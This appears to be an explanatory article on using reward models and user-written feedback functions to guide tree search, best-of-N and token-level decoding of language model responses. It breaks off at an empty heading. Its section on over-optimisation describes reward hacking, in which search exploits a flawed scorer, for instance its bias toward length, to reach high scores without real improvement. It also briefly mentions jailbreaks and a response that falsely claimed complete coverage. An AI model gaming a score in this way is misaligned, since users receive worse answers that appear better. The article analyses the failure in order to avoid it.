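# Reward models as user-defined feedback for tree search over language model responses

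## Reward models, sampling and search

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns a number that estimates how good the response is. AI companies build reward models mostly for training. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more common. Reward models can also be used without any training, by generating several answers to one prompt, scoring them all and keeping the best. Tree search also scores unfinished answers and focuses the remaining computation on the promising ones.

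Tree search can use any feedback function, meaning any function that takes a prompt and a full or partial response and returns a score. A reward model is one example. Others are a word count, a set of software tests, and a second language model with instructions from the user. In principle, users can therefore define what counts as a good answer and search for it without changing the language model that generates the responses. However, search finds responses that the function scores highly, which may not be what the user had in mind.

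### Responses as a tree

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the prompt and the text so far (the prefix) it computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A program picks one token, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. The loop stops, as *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (2025) describes it, at a special end token or at a length limit. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product of token probabilities:

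P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

The program can pick tokens in different ways, which Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, survey at length. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt yields different responses on different runs. Greedy decoding takes the likeliest token every time, and oddly enough this can miss the likeliest response. Suppose the first token is "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4, and suppose ten equally likely endings follow "Yes" but only one follows "No". Greedy decoding starts with "Yes" and ends at a response of probability 0.06, although a response of probability 0.4 was available down the other path. (The likeliest response need not be a good one either. Welleck and colleagues treat probability as just one possible stand-in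 for what the user would accept.)

The possible responses to a prompt form a tree. The prompt is the root, each branch is a possible next token, each point along the way is a prefix, and each leaf is a finished response. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses this picture, and lets a branch stand for a chunk of several tokens where that is more convenient. Even with a vocabulary of three tokens and responses ten tokens long, the tree has 59,049 leaves, and real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens. Nobody can score every leaf, so search relies on a language model, called the base model, to propose the parts of the tree worth visiting. The base model can be a finished chatbot or a raw pretrained model, and its weights (the numbers learned in training) stay fixed throughout the search.

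### Learning a score from comparisons

Whether a program passes its tests is easy to compute, but helpfulness is not, and people grade it unreliably on a numerical scale. Comparisons are often easier and more reliable, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory. Training a reward model therefore usually starts with pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a rater judges which response in each pair is better. The rater may be a person or, to save money, another language model; *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes both practices.

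Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, sets out the standard construction. Engineers take an existing language model and attach a small extra layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token of the response into a single number, r. They then need a rule that connects two such numbers to a rater's verdict. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B:

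P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, by minimising the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response is two points ahead and 2.13 when it is two points behind. In the second case, training adjusts the weights much more strongly to correct the ranking.

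The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and a score of 3.2 has meaning only relative to another score. If a rival response scores 1.2, the model predicts that raters would pick the first response about 88 times in 100. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that the added constant may vary from prompt to prompt. Raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so a reward model could give every answer about taxes five extra points and fit the data just as well. For this reason the text recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts fresh comparisons, by its calibration and by the behaviour it leads to, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality. A rule such as "stop searching once the score passes 3" is therefore unreliable with a reward model, though it would be sensible with a count of passed tests.

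Lambert stresses that the chosen response in a pair is only the better of the two, and both may be wrong. The score a reward model learns from these comparisons is therefore also relative.

The exact values of reward scores hardly matter for picking the best response. Sun (2024) argues in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model used for optimisation only needs to put responses in the right order, so any rescaling that keeps the order will do. The size of the gaps between scores does matter for a search method that averages scores over many continuations. A more practical restriction is that the standard reward model scores finished responses. To score a prefix, search needs something else, such as a value function, a model that predicts from the prefix what score the finished response will get.

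### One score, two uses

Training on a reward model's scores changes the language model permanently. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the first ChatGPT, samples responses, scores them with the reward model and updates the language model's weights, which affects every later prompt from every user. In search, a score affects only the response to the current prompt. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, call the first effect durable and the second transient, and they note that search carries no risk of the damage that training on a new objective can do to a model's other skills. However, search starts from scratch on each prompt, so it adds computation to every answer, while training requires a large amount of computation once.

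The two can share a goal. Trainers usually maximise the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The standard measure of that drift is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they separate. Rohatgi and colleagues write the ideal result as a reweighting of the base model's own probabilities:

ideal probability of y ∝ P(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

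Here β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the result closer to the base model and gives the score less influence. Training tries to build a new model that samples from this distribution. A search method can instead try to sample from it using the base model and the score. On this view, a user who searches with a custom score is trying to get roughly what a company would get by retraining the model on that score, but for one prompt at a time.

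Rejection sampling combines search with training. The engineer generates several responses to each of many prompts, scores them all, keeps the top ones and trains the language model on those. Without the training step, the procedure is just search. Lambert works through an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Selecting the best response to each prompt keeps one for every prompt, while selecting the five highest scores overall keeps two for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best score was only 0.6. The second method is suspect with a Bradley-Terry reward model, because the fifth prompt's low scores may reflect only an arbitrary constant added to all of that prompt's scores. Search on a single prompt avoids this problem because all the candidates answer the same prompt.

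### Best-of-N

The simplest search, best-of-N, samples N complete responses from the base model, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring one. A statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes this as using the reward model "as a reranker rather than as a training objective". The method works with almost any model, including one that a user can access only by sending and receiving text. It is also widely used, and Lambert says that related techniques are often used in the expensive "Pro" tiers of chat products.

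Take N = 3 and the prompt "How long do I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" Suppose the base model produces these responses, with invented scores:

- A: "Six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water." Score 1.4.
- B: "It depends how you like it." Score −0.3.
- C: four paragraphs on the history and nutritional value of eggs, with the advice to boil for ten minutes. Score 0.6.

Best-of-N returns A because it has the highest score. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the scores also predict that raters would choose A over B about 85% of the time and over C about 69% of the time, but best-of-N does not use these margins. If the base model had produced only B and C, the user would have received C, the ten-minute egg. Best-of-N can only return a response that was sampled, so its results depend on how much probability the base model gives to good responses.

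Best-of-N follows N separate paths from the root of the tree to a leaf and compares them only after all of them are complete. If a response goes wrong in its first sentence, the model still generates the rest of it. Tree search tries to avoid this wasted computation by scoring prefixes during generation.

### When the score and the goal come apart

Search maximises a score called the proxy reward, which only approximates the true reward, the quality that the user cares about. Welleck and colleagues describe two layers of approximation. A reward function stands in for the user's private standard of what is acceptable, and a trained scoring model often stands in for the reward function. Error can enter at either layer.

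Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. It is also commonly called reward hacking, which Sriraman and Block (2026) define in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* as exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward model to reach a high estimated reward without genuine improvement.

A common example is length. Lambert observes that average users often like long, complete answers, which can seem more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly. A reward model trained on such judgments learns to favor length, and it may add points for length even when the extra text is padding or wrong. Suppose this happens in the eggs example, and C scores 2.1 instead of 0.6. Suppose also that half of the base model's responses resemble A, 45% resemble B and 5% resemble C. Best-of-N then behaves as follows.

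| Responses sampled (N) | Average score of the returned response | Chance that it resembles A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.46 | 77% |
| 10 | 1.68 | 60% |
| 50 | 2.05 | 8% |

A little search helps, because it weeds out the useless B. Further search hurts, because sooner or later one of the samples resembles C, and once C is in the pool it always wins. Someone who watched only the score would see steady improvement all the way down. (The scorer here is wrong about just one response in twenty.)

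Real systems show the same curve. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that the accuracy of standard best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rises and then falls as N grows. Whether and how soon accuracy falls depends on the scorer's errors and the base model, and theorists have worked out some of the conditions.

Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. In over-optimisation, the proxy reward rises on new prompts as well as old ones, but it measures the wrong thing. Testing on more prompts will not reveal the problem if the test uses the same score.

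A reward function that the user writes by hand has the same problem. For example, someone who wants a concise summary might give a point for each word fewer than a hundred, which would give an empty summary the highest score.

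## What a feedback function is and how a user writes one

A feedback function takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, f(prompt, response). Tree search uses only this score, regardless of how the function computes it, so ten lines of code can replace a trained reward model. Search can also run with a bad feedback function, such as a word-count rule that gives an empty summary the top score.

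Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) argue for letting users supply the feedback function themselves. Their framework, *DeAL*, calls the user's function while the language model is still writing and weighs the result against the model's own token probabilities. They observe that objectives change over time and differ between users. Training one set of preferences into a model gets in the way of users who want something else, and fine-tuning a separate model for each objective creates a growing collection of models to maintain. Objectives can also be private. A company that has trained a scorer on confidential data may not want to give it to the language model's developer, and with search it doesn't have to.

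The easiest alternative to a feedback function is to put the objective in the prompt. Huang and colleagues object that language models do not reliably follow prompts, or the principles they learned in training. They cite jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a safety-trained model to produce what its training should prevent. How much this objection matters depends on the model and the request. The models in their keyword and word-limit experiments had only 3 to 7 billion parameters, and a current model will usually keep to a word limit if the prompt states one. The two methods also work together, because a good prompt makes good candidates more likely and the function selects among them.

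### Checks written as programs

The simplest feedback function is an ordinary program. The one below scores a product description by returning the share of three required words it contains, or zero if the description is longer than 60 words.

```
def f(prompt, response):
    words = response.lower().split()
    found = sum(k in words for k in ["battery", "warranty", "price"])
    return found / 3 if len(words) <= 60 else 0
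```

This function takes almost no compute to run and gives the same answer every time. But, as is usual with such checks, it tests what the user literally wrote rather than what they meant. The text "battery warranty price" gets full marks. And because `split` leaves punctuation attached, a description that ends in "a two-year warranty." gets no credit for its last word. Huang and colleagues' keyword check avoids a related problem by reducing words to their dictionary forms, so that "ran" counts as "run".

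For code, the usual check is a set of unit tests, small programs that run the submitted code on known inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Tests take longer to run than a word count and need a safe place to run. An incorrect program can pass if the tests cover too few cases.

### Reward models that take instructions

No short program measures helpfulness, so for qualities like this a user might download an existing reward model. The user then has nothing to write, and each score takes one pass through the model. However, the scores also reflect the preferences of whoever labelled the training data. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, includes hard pairs in which the wrong answer is more detailed or better formatted than the right one. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a conventional reward model, picks the right answer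 in 89.3% of the easy pairs but only 52.6% of the hard ones, where random guessing would get 50%.

RewardAnything is a reward model that takes a third input, a principle in plain English, such as a preference for concise language without jargon. It writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks all the candidates together. The researchers wrote 200 principles, trained the model on 150 and kept the other 50 for RABench, a test in which a model ranks responses by how well they follow a principle. RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 63.0% to 71.4% for three conventional reward models. Principles with clear priorities and structured rules generally worked better than looser ones.

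A strong model may not need special training. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, scored 82.5% on the same test. The comparison probably favors GPT-4.1, because it was one of the four language models whose consensus determined the reference rankings, although two people then checked each ranking. The training mattered more for the small model that RewardAnything is built on, Qwen3-8B, which scored 71.3% without it.

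*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a model that writes its own principles for each prompt, critiques the responses against them and gives each response a score from 1 to 10. It averaged 69.9% on four benchmarks, against 68.6% for a conventional reward model that the researchers trained from the same base. Taking 32 judgments per prompt and using a second model to discard the poor ones raised the average to 72.8%. But DeepSeek-GRM is much slower than a conventional reward model because it generates text for every score, and it did worse on questions with checkable answers (59.8% against 66.7%).

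A preliminary experiment by the same team is more useful to someone writing principles by hand. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, Gemma-2-27B chose correctly 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with principles it had written itself, and 68.0% with principles the researchers had filtered to keep those that led to correct verdicts. The filter relied on the right answers, so the experiment shows how much good principles can help but not how to find them. GPT-4o is a stronger judge, and its own principles made no real difference to its accuracy, while the filtered ones added less than two points.

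### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric breaks the user's standard into separate criteria. A language model can answer yes or no to whether a response meets each criterion, and the score is the share of yes answers. Scoring a response takes at least one model call.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a language model's verdicts depend on who writes the criteria. It uses 1,147 pairs of responses with human verdicts, selected to include difficult cases, such as those where the worse response is longer or better formatted. For each prompt, annotators wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no questions without seeing the responses. The rubrics included requirements that the prompt only implies, such as rest breaks and accessible routes in a walking tour for elderly people. The same language models then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves,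 and with the annotators' rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Model-written rubrics can favor the wrong response. One prompt asks for Java code that converts SQL queries into queries for the Mongo database and handles "all the cases". The human rubric required the response to say that this is unrealistic and list which queries it supports. The model-written rubric required particular software libraries and complete coverage, so it favored a response that falsely claimed to handle everything over an honest partial solution. Generating more rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four rubrics per prompt and 46.8% with 32.

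Rubrics that a language model writes from the prompt alone can even make judges less accurate. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), such rubrics lowered accuracy in all four reported comparisons, by 10 to 16 points, while the paper's own method of generating rubrics raised it by 3 to 17 points. RubricBench may show a small benefit instead because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that mislead a judge without a rubric. Either way, users who define the feedback for a search should write the criteria themselves, or at least edit them. *AdaPRA* (2026) instead describes a system that takes rubrics as input, applies them to long sequences of actions by an AI agent and can revise them as it goes. That may repair a bad rubric, but the user's standard is then no longer fixed.

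A language model judge can still make mistakes when given a good rubric. In one RubricBench case, the rubric required a complete, usable piece of code. The judge noted that response B lacked it but still chose B for its better explanation. Another judge counted satisfied items and picked the response with four out of five, although the missing item was mandatory. A user can prevent both mistakes by using the language model only to answer a separate question about each rubric item, then combining the answers in ordinary code that rejects any response missing a mandatory item.

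A judge's numerical grades can also change when the scale is reversed. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges the same rubrics twice, once with the highest number for the best responses and once with the lowest. After they converted the scores back to one scale, the two versions agreed less often than two runs of the same version in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. Gemma-4-31B repeated its own scores for summaries 97.7% of the time, but matched them only 80.8% of the time when the scale was reversed. Even with random sampling switched off, agreement between identical runs ranged from 64% to 98% across all combinations. The researchers suggest scoring each response in both directions and averaging the two scores, which takes one additional call.

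### One person's preferences

A user who finds it hard to state criteria might hope that a model could learn them from past behavior. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,830 pairs of responses. In each pair, a language model wrote one response to meet a particular user's criteria and the other to avoid them, while keeping both generally good. The best of the judges and reward models tested, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.94% accuracy in its best domain. The models had no information about the user, which makes this score less discouraging. They did better than chance partly because personal criteria overlap with what most people like.

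When the researchers pasted a user's past questions into the prompt, accuracy fell. When they trained a separate model to turn that history into a list of criteria and gave the list to the reward model, accuracy recovered and often passed the original level. With the user's true criteria, it was nearly perfect. Five reward models that the researchers fine-tuned for personalization scored between 49% and 68%. When the user can supply a written list of what they want, it appears to work better than a personal reward model, which also requires data and training.

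A personal model typically errs by learning general quality instead of individual taste. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) tests for this by fitting a scorer to some of one user's choices, then comparing its accuracy on that user's remaining choices with the accuracy of a scorer fitted to another user chosen at random. If the two are about equally accurate, personalization has added little.

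### What search needs from a score

Most of these accuracy figures come from comparing finished responses. A function can do well on such a test and still be awkward to use in search.

A pairwise judge picks the better of two responses without scoring either, so it does not fit the form f(prompt, response). Liu and colleagues note that such judges usually need extra techniques to handle more than two candidates. A model that scores a whole list together fits better, but a 7 in one list may not indicate the same quality as a 7 in another, which is a problem when tree search produces its candidates in batches.

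Tree search also needs scores for unfinished text. A function can check a prefix for a banned word, because later text cannot undo a violation. Checking for a required word is harder, since the word may still appear. Huang and colleagues point out that many scorers cannot rate a prefix at all, such as one that judges whether the finished response is harmless and within ten words. Their solution is lookahead, in which the language model continues the prefix for a while and the function scores the longer text.

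When a search uses lookahead, the compute needed for each call to the feedback function becomes important. In their keyword experiments, Huang and colleagues considered ten possible next tokens at each step and continued each by up to 32 tokens. For every token it keeps, such a search calls the function ten times and generates up to 320 tokens that it may throw away. A keyword check adds almost no compute to this, but a judge that writes a paragraph before each score would use most of the total.

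The score must also distinguish between candidates. If a function returns 1 only when all four required words are present, a response with three of them and a response with none both get 0, so the search can't favor the better one. Returning the fraction of required words present fixes this. Rubrics can also produce ties at the top of the scale. In another RubricBench case, two answers about drinking water met every item, and the judge broke the tie with a criterion that was not in the rubric. Whole-number scores from 1 to 10 can also tie. Liu and colleagues reduce ties by adding up repeated judgments, so 32 judgments give a total from 32 to 320.

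### Adding scores together

Users often want several things at once, and the natural way to combine them is a weighted sum:

f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂

Scores from different scorers are hard to combine because they use different scales. On RABench, the scores of the three conventional reward models had variances of 123, 12 and 3, while those of most language-model judges had variances close to 1. The first model's scores therefore have a standard deviation of about 11 points, compared with about one for a typical judge. Weighting the two equally would leave the judge with hardly any influence.

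Suppose a user gives a weight of one half to a reward model's score and one half to the fraction of four required words that appear in the response. The scores in this example are invented.

| Response | Reward score | Share of required words | Weighted sum | Weighted sum with reward ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.25 | **4.125** | 0.525 |
| B | 5 | 1.00 | 3.000 | **0.750** |
| C | 2 | 0.75 | 1.375 | 0.475 |

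Dividing the reward score by ten leaves its ranking of the three responses unchanged but changes the winner from A to B, because the sum depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Any divisor above 4 has this effect.

A common remedy is to subtract the lowest score among the candidates and divide by the range, so that each term runs from 0 to 1. The reward scores become 1, 0.5 and 0, the word shares become 0, 1 and 0.67, and B wins whatever units the reward model uses. But the result then depends on which candidates are present. If a fourth response is gibberish with a reward score of −22, the gap between A and B on the reward term shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. It is safer to compute the scale once, from a sample of typical responses, and reuse it.

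A sum also lets a high score on one term make up for failure on another. If a requirement is absolute, the function should check it first and reject any response that fails. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a reward for instruction following that combines programmatic checks for hard constraints with a learned yes-or-no model for soft ones. The function can also multiply the terms, so that a zero on either makes the product zero. If the terms are never negative, changing the units of one does not change which response scores highest.

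### Feedback that includes comments

A feedback function can return text along with its score. *Holistically Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Intricate Information Seeking* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for questions that take many web searches, such as the release dates of all the studio albums by Destiny's Child. A language model first writes a checklist of sub-goals. Each new node in the tree is a search query and the information it retrieves. The language model scores the query 1 if it pursues an unfinished sub-goal and 0 if it doesn't, and scores the information 0, 1 or 2 for how fully it answers the query. The system multiplies the two scores.

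The model also writes a progress report that lists which sub-goals are complete and which remain. The system uses this report to update the checklist, write the next query and decide when to stop. A score can show which branch to extend, but not what to add there. For the album question, nobody can list every sub-goal until a search shows how many albums exist, so the checklist has to change along the way.

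On FanOutQA, a collection of such questions, removing the progress reports lowered accuracy from 58.4% to 54.6%. Removing the query score lowered it to 57.2%, and removing the information score lowered it to 56.4%. These differences are small and come from one dataset, but they suggest that the progress reports contributed at least as much as the scores.

Comments can be wrong even when the score is right. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that compare two responses on several criteria before naming a winner. Training that rewarded only the correct winner raised accuracy on winners from 72.8% to 74.9%, but accuracy on the individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A judge can pick a winner by its length or style and then fill in the criteria to match. Training that also guided the choice of criteria and rewarded correct verdicts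 on each one raised accuracy on the criteria to 65.8%, which still left about a third of those verdicts wrong. These errors would not directly affect best-of-N, which ignores comments, but a search that revises its drafts or its checklist in response to comments would act on the wrong comments too.

### When the user cannot write the function

Some goals, such as making a robot dog trot, are easier to recognize than to define in a formula. A robot rewarded for moving forward may pull itself along by its front legs and drag the hind ones. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) applies tree search to the reward function itself. A language model writes a reward program from the user's description, a simulated robot trains on it, and a second model generates comments on video of the result. The system keeps every attempt in a tree, so it can return to an earlier program and revise it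 differently.

Across seven tasks, a video model scored ROOT's behavior 4.14 out of 5 for how well it matched the request, compared with 3.56 for the best earlier method. People preferred ROOT's behavior in 51% to 63% of comparisons. This is a smaller advantage but probably better evidence, because ROOT's search relies on comments from a video model.

*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches over reward programs for 17 simulated control tasks. It makes new programs by changing a term or a weight in an old one, or by combining parts of successful programs from different branches. It still needs a measure of real success, such as how often the robot completes the task, to decide which programs are good. RF-Agent and ROOT both need a lot of computation, because each candidate function requires a full training run before the search can judge it. In ROOT's experiments, each candidate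 took at least 20 million simulated steps.

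## How tree search uses the feedback

Tree search repeats a cycle in which the base model proposes ways to continue, the feedback function scores them, and a rule decides which ones receive more computation. Algorithms differ mainly in how much text separates one node from the next, which can be a single token, a longer segment, or the revision of a whole draft. This choice determines how often a user-written feedback function runs and whether it has to score unfinished text.

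### Tokens as nodes

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, let a reward model influence the choice of every token. At each step the base model rates all possible next tokens, and the program takes the k likeliest. It appends each one to the prefix, asks the reward model to score the k longer prefixes, and computes for each candidate token v:

score(v) = LM(v | prefix) + w × r(prefix + v)

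ARGS scores each candidate token as LM + w · r, where LM is the base model's rating of the token, r is the reward score, and w is a user-chosen weight. The greedy version keeps the token with the highest score and repeats until the response is long enough. With w = 0, this is the same as greedy decoding. Another version samples the token with probability proportional to exp(score / τ), where a higher temperature τ makes the probabilities more even. The main experiments used ten candidates per step, and raising the number to 40 made little difference.

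DeAL, the framework from Huang and colleagues that accepts a user's own function, also considers the k likeliest tokens. It scores each one after lookahead, with the drafted continuation attached:

c = log P(prefix) + λ × h(prefix + lookahead)

The feedback function is h, and λ is its weight. The program keeps the token with the highest c, discards the drafts and starts again from the new prefix. The logarithm of a probability is negative, and values closer to zero mean more likely text. Suppose two prefixes have the following invented values.

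| Prefix | log P | Feedback h | c at λ = 1 | c at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 0.2 | −0.80 | **−0.90** |
| B | −1.6 | 0.9 | **−0.70** | −1.15 |

The base model gives A about 1.8 times the probability of B, while the feedback function scores B higher. At λ = 1, the feedback determines the outcome, and B wins. At λ = 0.5, the base model's probabilities have more influence, and A wins. The two totals are equal at λ ≈ 0.86. As in any weighted sum, this value depends on the units of the feedback function.

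However large λ is, only tokens in the base model's top k can be selected. This restriction keeps out the strangest text, but a good continuation with an unlikely first word may never get a score.

Khanov and colleagues found that increasing the weight on the reward raises the average reward of the finished responses only up to a point, after which the average falls. This differs from over-optimisation as defined earlier, because the proxy reward itself goes down. They suspect that a large weight favors tokens that score well immediately, even if they make the response as a whole worse.

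### Segments as nodes

A search can also let the base model write a longer stretch before it scores anything. TreeBoN, from Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *TreeBoN*, does this with the budget of an ordinary best-of-N search. With its standard settings and a maximum length of 384 tokens, it works as follows:

1. The base model writes 128 different openings of 96 tokens each.
2. A scoring function for partial responses rates them, and the program keeps the best 32.
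3. The base model writes four different continuations of each survivor, again 96 tokens long, which brings the number back to 128.
4. The program prunes and extends twice more. A reward model then scores the 128 finished responses, and the program returns the best.

The base model writes 128 × 384 = 49,152 tokens, as many as best-of-128 would use on 384-token responses, but TreeBoN distributes them differently. For the question "Were unicorns easily caught in medieval times?", one low-scoring opening called unicorns mythological and then said that people caught them easily. Best-of-N would have finished that response, but TreeBoN dropped it and used the tokens on openings that explained that unicorns never existed.

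Repeated pruning also narrows the search. After three rounds, all 128 finished responses could descend from as few as two of the original openings. This is useful if those two were the best, but if the early scores were misleading, every response builds on a poor opening.

Segments can vary in length. CARDS, a method that Qiu and colleagues compare with theirs, ends a segment where the base model becomes very uncertain about the next token, on the theory that such points separate complete units of meaning. It then scores the segment and rewrites it until the score passes a threshold.

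A sentence is a natural segment for problems that people solve in steps. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, built TS-LLM, a framework that can use either sentences or tokens as segments. They used sentences for grade-school mathematics, with at most six children per node and a depth of eight, and tokens for a chat task, with up to 50 children per node and a depth of 64.

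A tree of sentences is much shallower and easier to search, but it leaves more out. Fifty tokens usually include nearly everything the base model is likely to write next, whereas six sampled sentences are a tiny part of what it might have written and may not include the right step. Feng and colleagues measured the effect on Game24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Raising the limit from six children to 50 increased the accuracy of one of their search methods from 43.8% to 80.7%.

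### The problem of scoring an unfinished response

ARGS and TreeBoN need to score partial responses, but developers train most reward models only on finished ones. Given a partial response, such a model scores it as if it were complete.

Qiu and colleagues tracked one reward model's score after each sentence of a response explaining statistical variance. The score dropped by 6.13 points after a sentence that ended "you can use the following formula:" and rose by 4.12 points two lines later, when the response began to define its symbols. The drop is reasonable if the response is judged as though it stopped at the colon, but it is useless for predicting the quality of the finished response, because the formula was about to appear.

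The researchers then tested directly whether a reward model's score for a partial response predicts its score for the full one. The base model generated a set of responses of up to 192 tokens to one prompt, and a reward model scored the first third of each response and the whole of it. A linear regression found barely any correlation between the two scores. Cutting the prefixes where a unit of meaning ended, as CARDS does, raised the correlation only slightly. The test used one prompt and one fairly small reward model, so the correlation may well be higher elsewhere. But the result is consistent with TreeBoN losing nearly all of its advantage over best-of-N when the researchers pruned its tree with an ordinary reward model.

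Lookahead is the most direct remedy, but the length it needs depends on the task. In DeAL's test on ten-word summaries, the 32 tokens of lookahead held about 11 words, so the function was scoring a nearly complete summary. It would be hard to predict how a long essay will end from the same 32 tokens. DeAL also drafts only one continuation of each prefix, always choosing the most likely next token, so a prefix whose draft turns out badly gets a low score even if most other continuations would have been good.

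### Learning to predict the final score

A value function replaces the drafts with a prediction. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, explain how a method named controlled decoding trains one. The base model completes a large number of prefixes, a reward model scores the finished responses, and the value function learns to predict the scores from the prefixes. Its target is the average final score if the base model continues on its own:

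V(prefix) = Σ P(continuation | prefix) × r(prefix + continuation)

During generation, the program adds V to the base model's log-probability for each candidate token, just as ARGS adds a reward. Feng and colleagues built TS-LLM's value function from similar data. They sampled solutions to training problems, checked the final answers, and trained a model to predict the outcome from each intermediate step.

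The same paper also tests a cheaper option, which is to ask a chatbot to rate the partial solutions. With the same 7-billion-parameter base model writing the steps, search solved 64.8% of Game24 puzzles using the learned value function and 21.0% using ratings from GPT-3.5. On grade-school mathematics, it solved 52.5% with the value function and 45.8% with GPT-3.5's ratings. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so the gap may be smaller today.

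Rashid and colleagues object to the use of an average as the target, and give a small counterexample. After prefix A, the base model writes a response worth 6 half the time and a response worth −6 the other half. After prefix B, it always writes a response worth 4. The values are

V(A) = 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−6) = 0 and V(B) = 4,

so the search picks B, although the best response starts with A.

Whether this is a mistake depends on how the rest of the response is generated. If the base model will finish it without help, B is the sensible choice, since A is equally likely to end very well or very badly. If search will guide the next steps too, it can avoid the bad ending after A and reach the one that scores 6. Rashid and colleagues' method, FaRMA, assumes that search guides every step. It trains the value of a prefix to equal the highest value among its one-token extensions, so the target is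 the value of the best ending instead of the average. This guarantees that FaRMA never ranks a prefix of the best response below another prefix, but only with unlimited training data and a sufficiently flexible model. In practice the values contain errors, and taking the maximum tends to select the extension whose value is most overestimated.

Rashid and colleagues show that a reward model trained on prefixes cut from comparison data can score the beginning of the best response below that of a worse one. This training assumes that the better response also has the better beginning, so a prefix's score depends on which endings happened to be in the dataset. Suppose the best response in the data starts with prefix P and beats a response that starts with Q, but two bad responses also start with P and lose to the one that starts with Q. P has then lost two of its three comparisons, so the trained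 model will score it below Q.

### Rewards from a preference-tuned model

TreeBoN gets its partial scores from a different source, a second language model that developers have tuned with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses without building a separate reward model. Its effect on each token is visible in the probabilities. If the original model opens a response with "No" 20% of the time and the tuned model does so 50% of the time, tuning has favored that token, and the logarithm of the ratio is ln(0.5 / 0.2) ≈ 0.92. If "Yes" has fallen from 60% to 30%, its log-ratio is about −0.69. The score of a prefix is a sum over its tokens:

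r(prefix) = Σ wₖ × log [ P_tuned(yₖ) / P_original(yₖ) ]

If the model is ideally tuned and the weights are equal, the sum is proportional to the change in a value function since the response began, so it can serve as a forecast even though nobody trained it as one. TreeBoN gives earlier tokens larger weights, but this seems to matter little. The weighted version beat best-of-N in 62.1% of comparisons and the unweighted version in 61.5%, each with a standard error of nearly three points. Qiu and colleagues note that these scores can be used to compare only prefixes of the same length, and that a badly tuned model will guide the search badly.

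The remedies differ in how well they suit a user with a new objective. Lookahead works immediately with any feedback function, including a few lines of code the user has just written. A value function must be retrained whenever the feedback function changes, and log-ratios need a language model that someone has already tuned on the relevant preferences. These last two methods leave the base model's weights fixed, but they still depend on training.

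### Monte Carlo tree search

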